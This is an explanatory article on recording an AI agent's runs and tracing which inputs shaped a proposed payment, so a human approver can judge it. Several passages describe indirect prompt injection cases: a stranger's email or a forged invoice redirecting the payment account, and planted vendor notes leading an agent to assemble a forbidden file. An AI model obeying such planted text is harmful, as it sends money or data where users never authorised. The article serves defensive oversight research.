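# Tracking which inputs shaped an AI agent's proposed action, and showing them to the person who approves it

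## What an approver needs to know about a proposed action

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a file, change a record or send money. Before a step with serious consequences, the software can stop and ask a person, the approver, to accept or reject it. The proposed action is a tool call that the agent has requested but the software has not yet carried out. It includes the call's arguments, which for a payment are the payee, the amount and the account.

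Before proposing an action, an agent reads requests, documents, tool results and stored notes, any of which may shape the proposal. Provenance is the record of where something came from and what produced it. Database researchers have long had methods for tracing a query's result back to the rows it derives from. Tracing an agent's proposal is harder because a language model turns the inputs into the output, and nobody wrote down the rule for how it does so. Can such methods still show which inputs caused a proposal, and do approvers make better decisions when they see that information?

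### The agent loop and the pause for approval

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for agents built on its Claude models.

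The context is all the text the model is given when it proposes an action, and a source is one removable piece of that context, such as an email or a tool result. In Codex, each prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, so an email that the agent opened at step two is still there when it proposes a payment at step nine. But the context cannot grow forever, so once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the earlier items with a smaller set. According to Bolin, part of that replacement is encrypted. This makes it harder to trace the payment back to the email later.

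The harness labels the items in the prompt to indicate how much weight each should have, but the labels don't isolate the items from one another. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the model conditions on every observation in its history, whatever its source. An outsider who can get text into the context can therefore steer the action, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

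OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes what happens when the model requests a tool that needs approval. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application obtains a decision and resumes the same run from that state. It can also store the state and resume later, so the approver may decide long after the agent stopped. Yan and colleagues call the moment between proposal and execution the commitment point. If the approver rejects the call in Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

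The approver mostly sees the call itself. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Under its draft tool specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, and the client software should show the user the call's inputs before sending them. The specification does not require the client to show where those inputs came from.

People who approve agents' actions already consider more than the inputs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment it ran in. They understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less clear about how the agents reached decisions and what data the agents used.

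### A payment to Harrow Print

Take an agent that handles invoices. The user asks it to pay Harrow Print's October invoice. The agent then reads:

- the invoice, with an amount of €1,840 and an account ending 2207;
- the supplier record, with an account ending 2207;
- an old stored note, with an account ending 9913;
- an email from an unknown sender, with an account ending 5530.

It proposes pay(Harrow Print, €1,840, account 2207), and the run pauses.

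The call looks right because the payee is the one the user named, the amount matches the invoice, and the account matches the supplier record. The approver may still have several questions about how those five sources relate to the call, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

### Influence, support and authority

A source *influences* an action if changing or removing the source changes the action or its probability. This is a causal claim, so the direct way to check it is to change the source and run the model again. The definition includes probability because a model can produce different outputs from the same context. Suppose the agent proposes account 2207 in 99 of 100 runs without the old note, and in 90 of 100 with it. The note influences the action by making it less likely, even in a run where the agent still proposes 2207.

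A source *supports* an action if its content is a good reason for the action, whether or not the model used it. An action has no content of its own to compare with a document, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, has the annotator first write down the proposition that must hold for the action to be justified. A third party then reads the source and judges whether, if taken as true, it warrants that proposition strongly enough to pass a threshold fixed in advance. For the payment, the proposition is roughly that Harrow Print has billed €1,840 for October and that the account ending 2207 belongs to Harrow Print. The invoice supports both halves and the supplier record supports the second, and they would do so even if the agent had never opened them.

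A source has *authority* over a choice if the user or a policy allows it to determine that choice. Someone has to check this against the user's request and the rules, because rerunning the model or reading the source won't settle it. Authority applies to one choice at a time. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge it separately for the tool and for each argument. In their example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its context includes an out-of-date address. The old address conflicts with the correct recipient but not with the decision to send an email.

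In the Harrow Print case, the user chose the payee and pointed to the invoice, so it is reasonable to take the amount from the invoice. The user did not specify the account. Suppose the company requires account numbers to come only from the supplier record. The status of each source for the account argument is then as follows:

| Source | Account it contains | Supports paying 2207? | Authority over the account? |
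| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | none | no | no |
| Invoice | 2207 | yes | no |
| Supplier record | 2207 | yes | yes |
| Old stored note | 9913 | no | no |
| Email from unknown sender | 5530 | no | no |

The table has no column for influence because the example doesn't include that information. The agent may have copied 2207 from the supplier record or the invoice, or weighed both against the note.

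Authority in this sense is narrower than permission to use a tool. The agent may have permission to call the payment tool for any supplier on the books, but that does not give an email the authority to determine which account is paid. Salerno and colleagues similarly urge designers to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

**Influence and support.** An input can influence an action without supporting it. In the numerical case above, the old note changes the probability of the payment but is no reason to make it. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a false item in an agent's memory causes an action while supporting nothing. Conversely, a test that removes one source at a time could find no influence from either the invoice or the supplier record, even though both support the payment. Both contain 2207, so if someone deletes one, the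 agent may well take the number from the other.

Earlier work on attribution, which assigns each source a share of the responsibility for an output, made this distinction under other names. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that support a statement, and *contributive* attribution finds sources that caused the model to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) restricted the contributive kind to training data, while *ContextCite* (2024) studied it for pieces of the context, which is the case that matters to an approver. The 2023 paper also offers a test for telling the two kinds apart, which is whether the attribution would stay the same if a different model had produced the same output. Corroboration would, because it does not depend on the model, but influence might not.

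*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar payment. A user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but leaves out the account number, which a banking tool then supplies. The number has to influence the transfer, because the agent can't complete it otherwise, but the tool has no authority to choose the recipient. An alarm that went off whenever outside data influenced a payment would therefore flag many legitimate payments. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which one document contains both legitimate data and an unauthorized instruction. The user asks for a payment to account B, and the invoice gives the correct amount but also says to send the money to account C.

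The worry for Harrow Print is that the agent took 2207 from the invoice and ignored the supplier record, which is the authoritative source. The account would be correct, but the company's rule forbids getting it that way. The call would be identical to one that followed the rule.

**Support and authority.** Under that rule, the invoice is a good reason to believe that 2207 is the right account, but it is not allowed to determine the account. Liao and colleagues note that unauthorized evidence need not be false or malicious. The rule matters when someone forges an invoice, because without it the forger decides where the money goes. Payment fraud by email is common, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025.

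### Why influence matters when the action looks correct

An approver could reasonably reply that they don't need to know what influenced the model. They can check that 2207 matches the supplier record and approve. That works well for this payment, and if every check were as quick, there would be little reason to trace inputs.

Some faults, however, don't show up in the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, but the agent built the file from the wrong material several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs to know what the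 user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two.

The other reason is that a trusted lookup can mask the influence of stale or untrusted text, as Liao and colleagues point out, and that text may affect the next run. If the supplier record fails to load in November, the agent may take the account from the old note instead. Someone who approves Harrow Print's invoice every month would want to know about that risk in October, while the payment is still correct.

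### What kind of link, and what kind of mistake

Links between a source and an action differ in reliability, and Wang and colleagues sort them by origin. A *recorded* link is one the software logged, such as the harness placing the old note in the context before the model proposed the payment. An *inferred* link is one a person or program worked out afterwards, by rerunning the model without the note or by judging whether the invoice justifies the amount. A *declared* link is the agent's own statement, such as that it took the account from the supplier record. Wang and colleagues rank this kind weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions.

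On its own, a log of inputs will overstate their influence. If a step reads ten documents but depends on only one, the log will still list all ten.

An approver can err by accepting a wrong output or proposal (*overreliance*) or by rejecting a right one (*underreliance*). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 account of the misuse and disuse of automation. Approving a payment to 5530 would be overreliance, and rejecting the payment to 2207 would be underreliance. A provenance display could itself cause that rejection if the approver notices a stranger's email among the inputs and becomes alarmed.

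Counting correct decisions is not enough to tell whether approvers are doing their job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Someone who approves everything from a highly accurate agent will be right most of the time without that ability.

### From the run to the approver's screen

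The first step is to review what databases and workflow systems can already establish about an output and its inputs. For an agent, the next step is to record the run in a trace, a stored record of its steps, inputs and outputs, and to decide how finely to divide it, such as whether to treat the stranger's email as one source or each sentence as a separate source. Labels that travel with the data can then narrow down which sources could have influenced the payment. To measure which ones did, an investigator has to change the inputs and run the model again, or look for signs inside the model. The investigator also has to check the agent's own reasons and citations, and then whether the payee, the amount and the account each came from a source with authority over it. The last step is to show approvers the result and count how many wrong payments and how many right ones they stop.

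## What database and workflow provenance can establish

Suppose an ordinary program, with no language model, had prepared the payment to Harrow Print. Its author would have written the rule for combining the inputs as a database query, and anyone could trace each part of the payment back through the query to its source. Database researchers have defined several kinds of provenance for this situation, which differ mainly in how much of the derivation they keep.

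A relational database stores data as rows in tables. Suppose the invoice is a row, *i*, with a payee, an amount and an account, and the supplier record is a row in another table, *s*, with a payee and an account. The query first collects every account listed for Harrow Print in either table and merges duplicates, then pairs the invoice amount with each account. Both rows contain 2207, so the query produces a single payment, pay(Harrow Print, €1,840, account 2207). The old note and the stranger's email are in neither table, so they can't affect the payment.

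This query accepts an account number from either row, which breaks the company's rule that account numbers come only from the supplier record. A query shown later follows the rule and produces the same payment on this data.

### Lineage, witnesses and copied values

A data warehouse gathers data from many sources into summary tables. In *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, Cui and Widom (2000) wanted users to be able to pick a surprising entry in such a table and retrieve the rows that produced it. They defined the *lineage* of an output row one operation at a time. For a single operation, it is the largest set of input rows such that the operation, applied to that set, yields exactly the output row and every row in the set contributes to the result. For a longer query, one repeats this step, working back from the output to the stored tables.

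In one example, a query joins two tables, keeps only the rows with a value above zero, and sums those values by group. The total for one group is 8. The lineage of that total includes the rows with values 3 and 5 and the row that the query joined them to. It leaves out a row with value 0 because the filter removed it.

For Harrow Print, the account number and the whole payment have the same lineage, {*i*, *s*}. Lineage doesn't show whether producing the output requires both rows or only one.

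*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes the source data that influenced an output's existence (*why-provenance*) from the places its values came from (*where-provenance*). *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance in terms of witnesses, which are sets of input rows sufficient for the output to appear. Why-provenance is a particular collection of witnesses computed from the query. For the account number, it contains {*i*} and {*s*}, since either row is enough. For the payment, it contains {*i*} and {*i*, *s*}, and {*i*, *s*} is not minimal because the invoice alone suffices.

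Where-provenance traces a value to the cells it came from, where a cell is one column of one row. The €1,840 comes from the amount cell of the invoice, and 2207 comes from the account cells of both rows. An approver would probably find this the most natural kind to click, but it omits rows that affected the result without supplying any of its text. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a query that lists travel agencies offering boat tours. If the query takes the agency's name from the table of tours, the name's where-provenance contains only cells from that table, even though the agency would not appear in the result without its row in the table of agencies.

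Cheney and colleagues show that two queries written differently can have different provenance even if they return the same results on every possible database. In the travel example, the query could take the name from the table of agencies instead, which would change the where-provenance but not the results. Adding a redundant join can likewise add a witness. The *minimal* witnesses, however, are the same for all equivalent queries. This difference will matter for language models, where there is no written query to consult.

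### Provenance polynomials

A list of witnesses still loses some of the derivation, such as whether the query used a row twice. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows how to keep this information in a polynomial for each output row, called its *how-provenance*. Each input row gets a variable. The query adds the variables when rows offer alternative ways to reach the same output, as in a union, and multiplies them when it uses rows jointly, as in a join.

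The account number can come from the invoice or the supplier record, so its polynomial is

*i + s*.

The payment needs an amount, which only the invoice has, together with an account number:

*i·(i + s) = i² + i·s*.

Each term represents one derivation. The derivation *i²* uses the invoice twice, for the amount and the account, while *i·s* takes the amount from the invoice and the account from the supplier record.

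Setting a row's variable to zero shows what happens if that row is removed. Setting *i* to zero leaves *s* for the account number, so 2207 is still in the result, but the payment becomes 0·(0 + *s*) = 0 and disappears. Setting *s* to zero leaves *i* for the account number and *i²* for the payment, so both remain. By this test, the payment depends on the invoice, but the account number it contains does not.

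Green and colleagues give an example in which the distinction affects trust. Two output rows have the same contributing inputs, *r* and *s*, but the first has the polynomial 2*s*² + *rs* and the second has 2*r*² + *rs*. Each has three derivations. If someone stops trusting *r* and sets it to zero, the first row still has two derivations, both from *s* alone, while the second has no derivations left.

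Substituting different values into the same polynomial gives other information about the output row. If the tables hold five copies of *r* and one of *s*, 2*r*² + *rs* comes to 55, the number of copies of the output row the query would produce. According to *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011), polynomials are the most general provenance for *positive* queries, which use selection, projection, join and union but no subtraction or negation. Storing the polynomials is enough to compute the other annotations later.

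*Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes how to simplify a polynomial by dropping the coefficients, then the exponents, then any redundant terms. For the payment, *i² + i·s* becomes *i + i·s* and then *i*, because the invoice (*i*) is sufficient alone whenever it and the supplier record (*s*) are both present. The simplified polynomial correctly predicts whether the payment appears after any deletion, but it omits the supplier record, the only source with authority over the account.

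### Causes and responsibility

Lineage can be too long to read. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of someone who wants to learn about Tim Burton and queries a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton. The results unexpectedly include Music and Musical, and the combined lineage of those two answers has 137 rows. The paper therefore ranks rows by how much each one matters.

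A row is a *counterfactual cause* of an answer if removing it removes the answer. This misses cases with a backup, so Meliou and colleagues add a weaker notion. A row is an *actual cause* if one can first remove some set of other rows, called a contingency, such that the answer is still there and removing the row then makes it disappear. The *responsibility* of a row is

1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency),

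and it is 0 if the row is not a cause at all. Whoever asks the question also decides which rows count as candidates, and the rest stay fixed. For the payment, the candidates here are the invoice and the supplier record.

The account number 2207 appears in both the invoice and the supplier record, so removing the invoice alone does not remove it. If the supplier record is removed first, removing the invoice does. The smallest contingency is therefore one row, the supplier record, which gives the invoice a responsibility of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The supplier record also has responsibility 1/2, by the same argument with the rows swapped.

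Removing the invoice alone removes the whole payment, so the invoice's smallest contingency is the empty set and its responsibility is 1. The supplier record has a responsibility of 0 because no contingency works for it. Removing the record leaves the payment in place while the invoice is present, and once the invoice is gone there is no payment left to remove.

The account list requires a query with unions. Meliou and colleagues state their definitions for queries without unions, but *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) notes that the definitions apply unchanged to queries with them.

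In the film example, Tim Burton's one musical, "Sweeney Todd", has responsibility 1/3 for the answer Musical, because two other directors called Burton must be removed before the answer depends on that film. Those directors also rank near the top, so the user can see that the query was ambiguous. "Manon Lescaut", by Humphrey Burton, has responsibility 1/5.

A responsibility of 0 for the supplier record would mislead an approver who cares about the account. The record gets 0 because the invoice is treated as a single input, so deleting it removes both the amount and the account number. If the invoice's amount and account number are separate inputs, *a* and *b*, the polynomial for the payment becomes *a·(b + s)*. The amount then has responsibility 1, and the invoice's account number and the supplier record have 1/2 each. Splitting the invoice changes the supplier record's responsibility without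 changing the payment or the query.

Responsibility scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the credit. If a payment needs both rows, so that its polynomial is *i·s*, each row has responsibility 1 and the total is 2. Scores that divide a fixed total among the inputs, such as Shapley values, are calculated differently.

### Workflows and opaque steps

Many computations involve several programs rather than a single query. A scientific workflow, for example, may run a simulation, pass the output to a statistics package and plot the result. The system that manages the workflow usually has no access to what happens inside the programs, so workflow provenance records what went into each step and what came out.

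W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives a common vocabulary for this. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a document. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent*, in a broader sense than an AI agent, is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including a person, a company or a piece of running software. Among the relations that connect them are:

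- *used*, from an activity to an entity that it began to use;
- *wasGeneratedBy*, from a new entity to the activity that produced it;
- *wasDerivedFrom*, from an entity to an earlier one that it was made from or affected by.

In the Harrow Print run, the request, invoice, supplier record, old note and email are entities. The model call that proposes the payment is an activity that used all five and generated another entity, the proposed action. The software can log all these links as they occur.

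The third relation, derivation, is harder to record. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and generated the painting, but one wouldn't normally say the painting was derived from that paint. Derivation requires an activity to use the input and then generate the output, but a record of both steps doesn't establish derivation, and W3C doesn't specify how to determine the rest. The provenance record therefore leaves open whether the payment was derived from the stranger's email.

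*Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard assumption in workflow systems that each step is a black box whose every output depends on every input. Its example is a workflow in which car dealers bid for a buyer's order. Coarse records show the request, the bids and the sale, but can't be used to determine whether a dealer would still have made the sale if one particular Toyota Prius had not been on the lot. A dealer's step also has internal state, such as its earlier bids to the same buyer, that can affect the next bid without appearing among the step's inputs. An AI agent's stored notes can influence its proposed actions in the same way.

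That paper's remedy is to write as much of each step as possible in a query language, so that the system can derive polynomials for it. The bid price calculation remains an opaque function, so Amsterdamer and colleagues assume that every output of that function depends on every input. *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) gives procedures for tracing through arbitrary programs that use whatever properties of the programs are known, and still work when none are. If an opaque program handles its input rows one at a time, one can match each output to its own row without knowing what the program does.

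### When the opaque step is a language model

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to record a language model call as an activity. Under the black-box assumption, though, the payee, the amount and the account each depend on all five sources, so the stranger's email has the same status as the supplier record. The problem gets worse over a long run, as the context grows until an output depends on nearly everything the agent has read.

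To do better, one would want the equivalent of a polynomial for the model call. The first obstacle is that there are no known operations to compute it from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, accept that they cannot track provenance through the model's computation and instead reconstruct it afterwards from the model's answers. For Harrow Print, at least three rules are consistent with the proposed action:

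| Where the account may come from | Provenance of the payment | Without the supplier record | Without the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either source | *i·(i + s)* | payment remains | no payment |
| Supplier record only | *i·s* | no payment | no payment |
| Invoice only | *i·i* | payment remains | no payment |

Only the second rule follows company policy. In a database, the query shows which rule applied. With a model, we have to infer the rule from its behaviour, and deleting whole sources does not distinguish the first rule from the third. Blanking out only the account number on the invoice would distinguish them, because the model would still propose the payment under the first rule but not under the third.

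Even that test assumes that deletion works the same way for a model as for a database. For a positive query, setting a variable to zero gives exactly the result the query would return after the deletion, and adding rows never removes an answer. Neither guarantee holds for a model. Deleting the supplier record changes the model's prompt, and the model may then search again, ask the user for the account or take 9913 from the old note. A change in the proposal could therefore reflect the model's response to the missing record more than any earlier reliance on it.

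Lin and colleagues measured how often extra text disturbs an answer. For questions about documents, they found a small excerpt that led the model to the same answer as the full text, then sampled 100 larger excerpts containing it. Across three workloads, the larger excerpts produced the same answer on average 91 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 94 percent with GPT-4o and 88 percent with Gemini 2 Flash. For a positive database query, the figure would be 100 percent. The tests used question-answering tasks and models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would choose a payment. They do show that database-style reasoning about deletion can approximate a model's behavior well, but that it isn't safe to assume it holds in a particular case.

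When a database query includes subtraction, as in "all invoices except disputed ones", adding a row can remove an answer. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) explains that the polynomials ordinarily used to record how rows produce an answer then lose their generality. An agent that handles invoices will have to handle many such exceptions. It should pay unless the supplier has changed its bank, someone has already paid, or an email reports a dispute.

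Randomness is a further difficulty, because a model samples from a probability distribution, whereas a query returns the same result each time. Lin and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions and documents from each workload and ran each pair 50 times with the randomness setting at zero. On average, the most common answer accounted for 93 to 99 percent of runs when they compared the exact text, and 97 percent or more when a model judged whether the answers meant the same thing. The noise is therefore small for short answers at that setting. But many agents use a higher setting, and small differences can accumulate over a long run. Testing whether a payment depends on an invoice then means estimating how much less likely the payment becomes without the invoice, which takes repeated runs.

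The remaining obstacle, which seems the most basic, is that a model reads its instructions and data together, whereas a database query is fixed and the rows can't change it. The stranger's email could supply an account number, or it could change how the model treats the other sources. A provenance polynomial has no term for an input that changes the formula. For example, an email saying "ignore the account on file" contributes no value to the payment but might still determine where the money goes.

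### What survives

The exact methods still apply to the parts of the run that are ordinary software. When the agent looks up Harrow Print, a database query fetches the supplier record, and these methods can trace the text that enters the context back to the stored row. They can also trace stored notes if the memory system tracks them. *TOKI* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, attaches polynomial-style provenance to stored facts and uses a model to settle contradictions when new facts are written. With a record like that, an approver could find out which earlier conversation produced the note about account 9913, but not how the note affected the proposal.

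Minimal witnesses also apply to AI models, in a weaker form. Equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses, so the witnesses depend on what a computation returns, not on how it is written, and we can look for them by rerunning the model. Lin and colleagues' tool, BLIP, searches for an excerpt from which the same model gives an equivalent answer, and keeps trimming it until removing any one more sentence would change the answer. One of their uses is a project in which journalists extract officers' names from police records. A single case file can run to 35 pages, and a short excerpt that reproduces the answer gives the journalist somewhere to start checking.

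Such an excerpt is enough for the model to produce the same output, but it may not explain that output to a person. A model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might give the same answer from the number 3 alone. Lin and colleagues point out that {3} would then be a minimal witness but a useless explanation. The problem is less severe in a database, because whoever wrote the query chose the rule that produces the output from a witness. An agent's rule is unknown, so a set of sources that reproduces the payment may not justify it. For Harrow Print, the search could well return the invoice alone. An approver who saw only the invoice might conclude that the agent had not used the supplier record, when the search had shown only that the agent could propose the same payment without it.

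The black-box assumption also sets an upper limit on which sources could have influenced the proposed action. Under W3C's definitions, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. A source with no chain of use and generation leading to the model call therefore can't have influenced the action, whatever happened inside the model. If the stranger's email had arrived after the agent proposed the payment, or had stayed unopened in a mailbox that the agent never searched, the approver could rule it out. This holds only if the record is complete, and a single note loaded from memory without a log entry would undermine it.

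## Recording an agent run and choosing the level of detail

To find out where account 2207 came from, an investigator needs a trace containing the model's full input when it proposed the payment. The trace also has to describe the model and its tools well enough for someone to run the step again with one source changed. Ordinary logs often don't record enough for either purpose, because engineers mostly set them up to find slow or broken steps.

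### What to store at each step

The most important item to record is the exact text the harness sent to the model. Copies of the five sources aren't a substitute, since the harness may have cut the email short or put a label in front of it. The harness can save each piece of text once and log, for each model call, the ordered list of pieces in the prompt. This takes less storage than saving every prompt whole, because each prompt normally repeats the one before. If every step adds the same amount of text, nine full prompts take up 45 units of storage, while the individual pieces take up 9.

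The trace also needs the model's response, the arguments and result of every tool call, and every read or write of a stored note. For each read, it should include the version the agent saw, because a later run may overwrite the note. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for rerunning agents on financial tasks, adds the tool definitions, the parser that turns the model's text into a tool call, the rule for when the agent stops, and the state of the systems around the agent. It also recommends logging both the settings the developer requested and those the software actually sent. The trace should include the random seed too, although using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same output.

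Even a full trace doesn't preserve the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats a prompt rerun a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change over time. It can rerun the agent's program with the old model responses and tool results, which tests the program but not the model. It also has an experimental mode for changing part of a run, but substituting a tool result currently changes only the saved output, and the rerun doesn't use it. An investigator who substituted a different supplier record would not find out what the agent would have done with it.

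If the agent looks up Harrow Print live in December, the proposal may also change because someone has edited the supplier record since October. Playing back October's results avoids this, but only for the lookups the agent made in October. An agent that no longer has the old note may search the mailbox for something new, so *Replayable Financial Agents* requires an explicit rule for tool calls with no stored result. If the agent can write notes, the investigator must also reset them between attempts, or the agent will read notes from the first attempt during the second.

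### What standard traces leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into *spans*, which can be nested. Each span records one timed operation, with its status and other details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the details to record for an agent, including the temperature (the setting for randomness), the seed and the number of tokens. It has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the one that responded, since a request for "gpt-4" may get an answer from "gpt-4-0613".

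OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says software should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs unless someone opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A default trace of the Harrow Print run would show that the agent opened an email and looked up a supplier, and how long each took, but it would not contain the numbers 2207, 9913 or 5530. Even after someone opts in, the software may truncate the messages.

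These conventions are still changing. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) notes that they now cover agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, and that their overall status is "Development". TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says content capture is still opt-in in the newer version.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting references to it on the spans. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents on recorded runs, instead removes secrets before it writes anything to disk. Storing references seems right for payments. Deleting sensitive text is riskier because an account number is both sensitive and the value an approver most needs to trace. Replacing each account number with a consistent placeholder would preserve the match between the invoice and the supplier record, though a rerun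 would then use slightly different text.

Formats also differ between vendors. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) checked how much of a decision a reader could reconstruct from six vendors' formats, including whose authority and which policy the agent acted under. Strict completeness scores ranged from 42.9 to 85.7 percent, and the agent's reasoning was a gap across the formats. With one annotator and one worked example per vendor, the study is too small to rank the vendors.

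### Turning a log into a graph

A log lists events in order, but an approver wants to trace the payment back to its inputs. PROV-AGENT makes this possible by adding types for the parts of an agent run to the W3C standard. A model invocation *uses* a prompt and a model and *generates* a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. A tool execution *was informed by* the invocations it relied on. Souza and colleagues collect these links with a wrapper around the model and a one-line marker on each tool.

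Souza and colleagues' use case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses how to print each layer and every decision feeds into the next. A query can trace a faulty decision back to the model's response and then to the sensor data, and forward to the later layers it affected. They demonstrated such queries on a workflow that mimics the printer's, but did not measure how complete or accurate the graphs were.

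In the Harrow Print run, the same kind of query would trace the proposal back only to the prompt, because the prompt is a single entity that contains all five sources. For the query to reach the individual sources, the harness must also log which pieces it put into the prompt. The pending payment would appear only as a model response, because it is not yet a tool execution. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, log approvals as separate events, so someone can later look up which risky actions needed approval and who allowed or denied them. On a small coding task, their largest graph file was 157 kilobytes and typical queries took 13 to 31 milliseconds, so neither file size nor query time is an obstacle at that scale.

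Their "why" query is less useful than its name suggests. The graph links each action to the one immediately before it, and the query follows those links. If the agent happened to open the stranger's email just before proposing the payment, the query would trace the payment back to the email just because of their order.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) works on logs that contain no links and uses better evidence than the order of events. It adds an exact link when a tool call's arguments mention an identifier, such as a file name or web address, that an earlier call returned. Weaker matches, such as a shared value, become candidate links. A language model may then propose edits to the graph, and the software rejects any that break the order of events. Exact, candidate and model-proposed links stay distinguishable. The number 2207 would probably count as a shared value, giving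 the payment one candidate link to the invoice and another to the supplier record.

AgentTrails can also compare runs. It groups similar tool calls from different runs by features such as the tool's name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, and the neighbouring steps, then merges each group into one node. Each merged link shows how many runs contain it. Someone who approves Harrow Print's invoice every month could see that the supplier lookup fed the payment in every run except November's. It is not yet clear how accurate the links are. Wu and colleagues have hand-annotated 234 links in 10 traces and call the early results promising, but the full evaluation is still under way.

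### What no log contains

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and defined nine relations that a trace might need to express. Applied to the payment, they look like this:

| Relation | What it would assert about the payment | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The model call had the email in its prompt | Read the log |
| Generate | The supplier lookup returned the supplier record | Read the log |
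| Update | A newer note replaced the one about 9913 | Read the log if the memory keeps versions, otherwise infer it |
| Derive | The note about 9913 came from an earlier conversation | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Trigger | The user's request caused the lookup | Rerun, unless the software starts the step automatically on an event |
| Depend-on | The account would differ without the supplier record | Rerun with a change, or track the flow of data |
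| Support | The supplier record is good reason to believe 2207 is right | Judge the content |
| Contradict | The old note and the supplier record give different accounts | Judge the content |
| Invalidate | The supplier record makes the old note unusable | Judge the content, the dates and the authority |

Depend-on is the relation closest to influence on an argument, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it can't be determined from a log, however detailed. Logging every token would show more precisely what the model received, but not what it would have proposed given different input.

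Measuring how well a system recovers these relations is also hard, partly because a single run can have several defensible graphs. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the payment depends on the invoice's copy of 2207 when the supplier record has the same number. None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the action. Wang and colleagues may have missed a relevant benchmark, because they chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and coded them without an independent second coder.

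### Six levels of detail

The same run can be described at six levels, from the whole run down to a *text span*, a stretch of words within a source. (Text spans have nothing to do with OpenTelemetry's timed spans.)

| Level | Question it answers | Record for the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | Which task led here? | "Pay Harrow Print's October invoice" → one payment awaiting approval |
| Step | What did the agent read and do beforehand? | Request, invoice, supplier lookup, old note, email, proposal |
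| Tool call | What exactly will happen, and what did each tool return? | pay(Harrow Print, €1,840, account 2207); supplier lookup → 2207 |
| Argument | Where could each value have come from? | Payee: request. Amount: invoice. Account: invoice or supplier record |
| Claim | Is there good reason for it? | "2207 belongs to Harrow Print": invoice and supplier record support it |
| Text span | Which words matter? | "2207" in the supplier record's account field and on the invoice |

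A run-level record costs almost nothing, but it would look the same if the email had steered the agent.

Steps are easy to log but tiring to read. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, and gives 64 for a representative run of a database assistant. A list of steps also shows the stranger's email in the same way as the supplier record.

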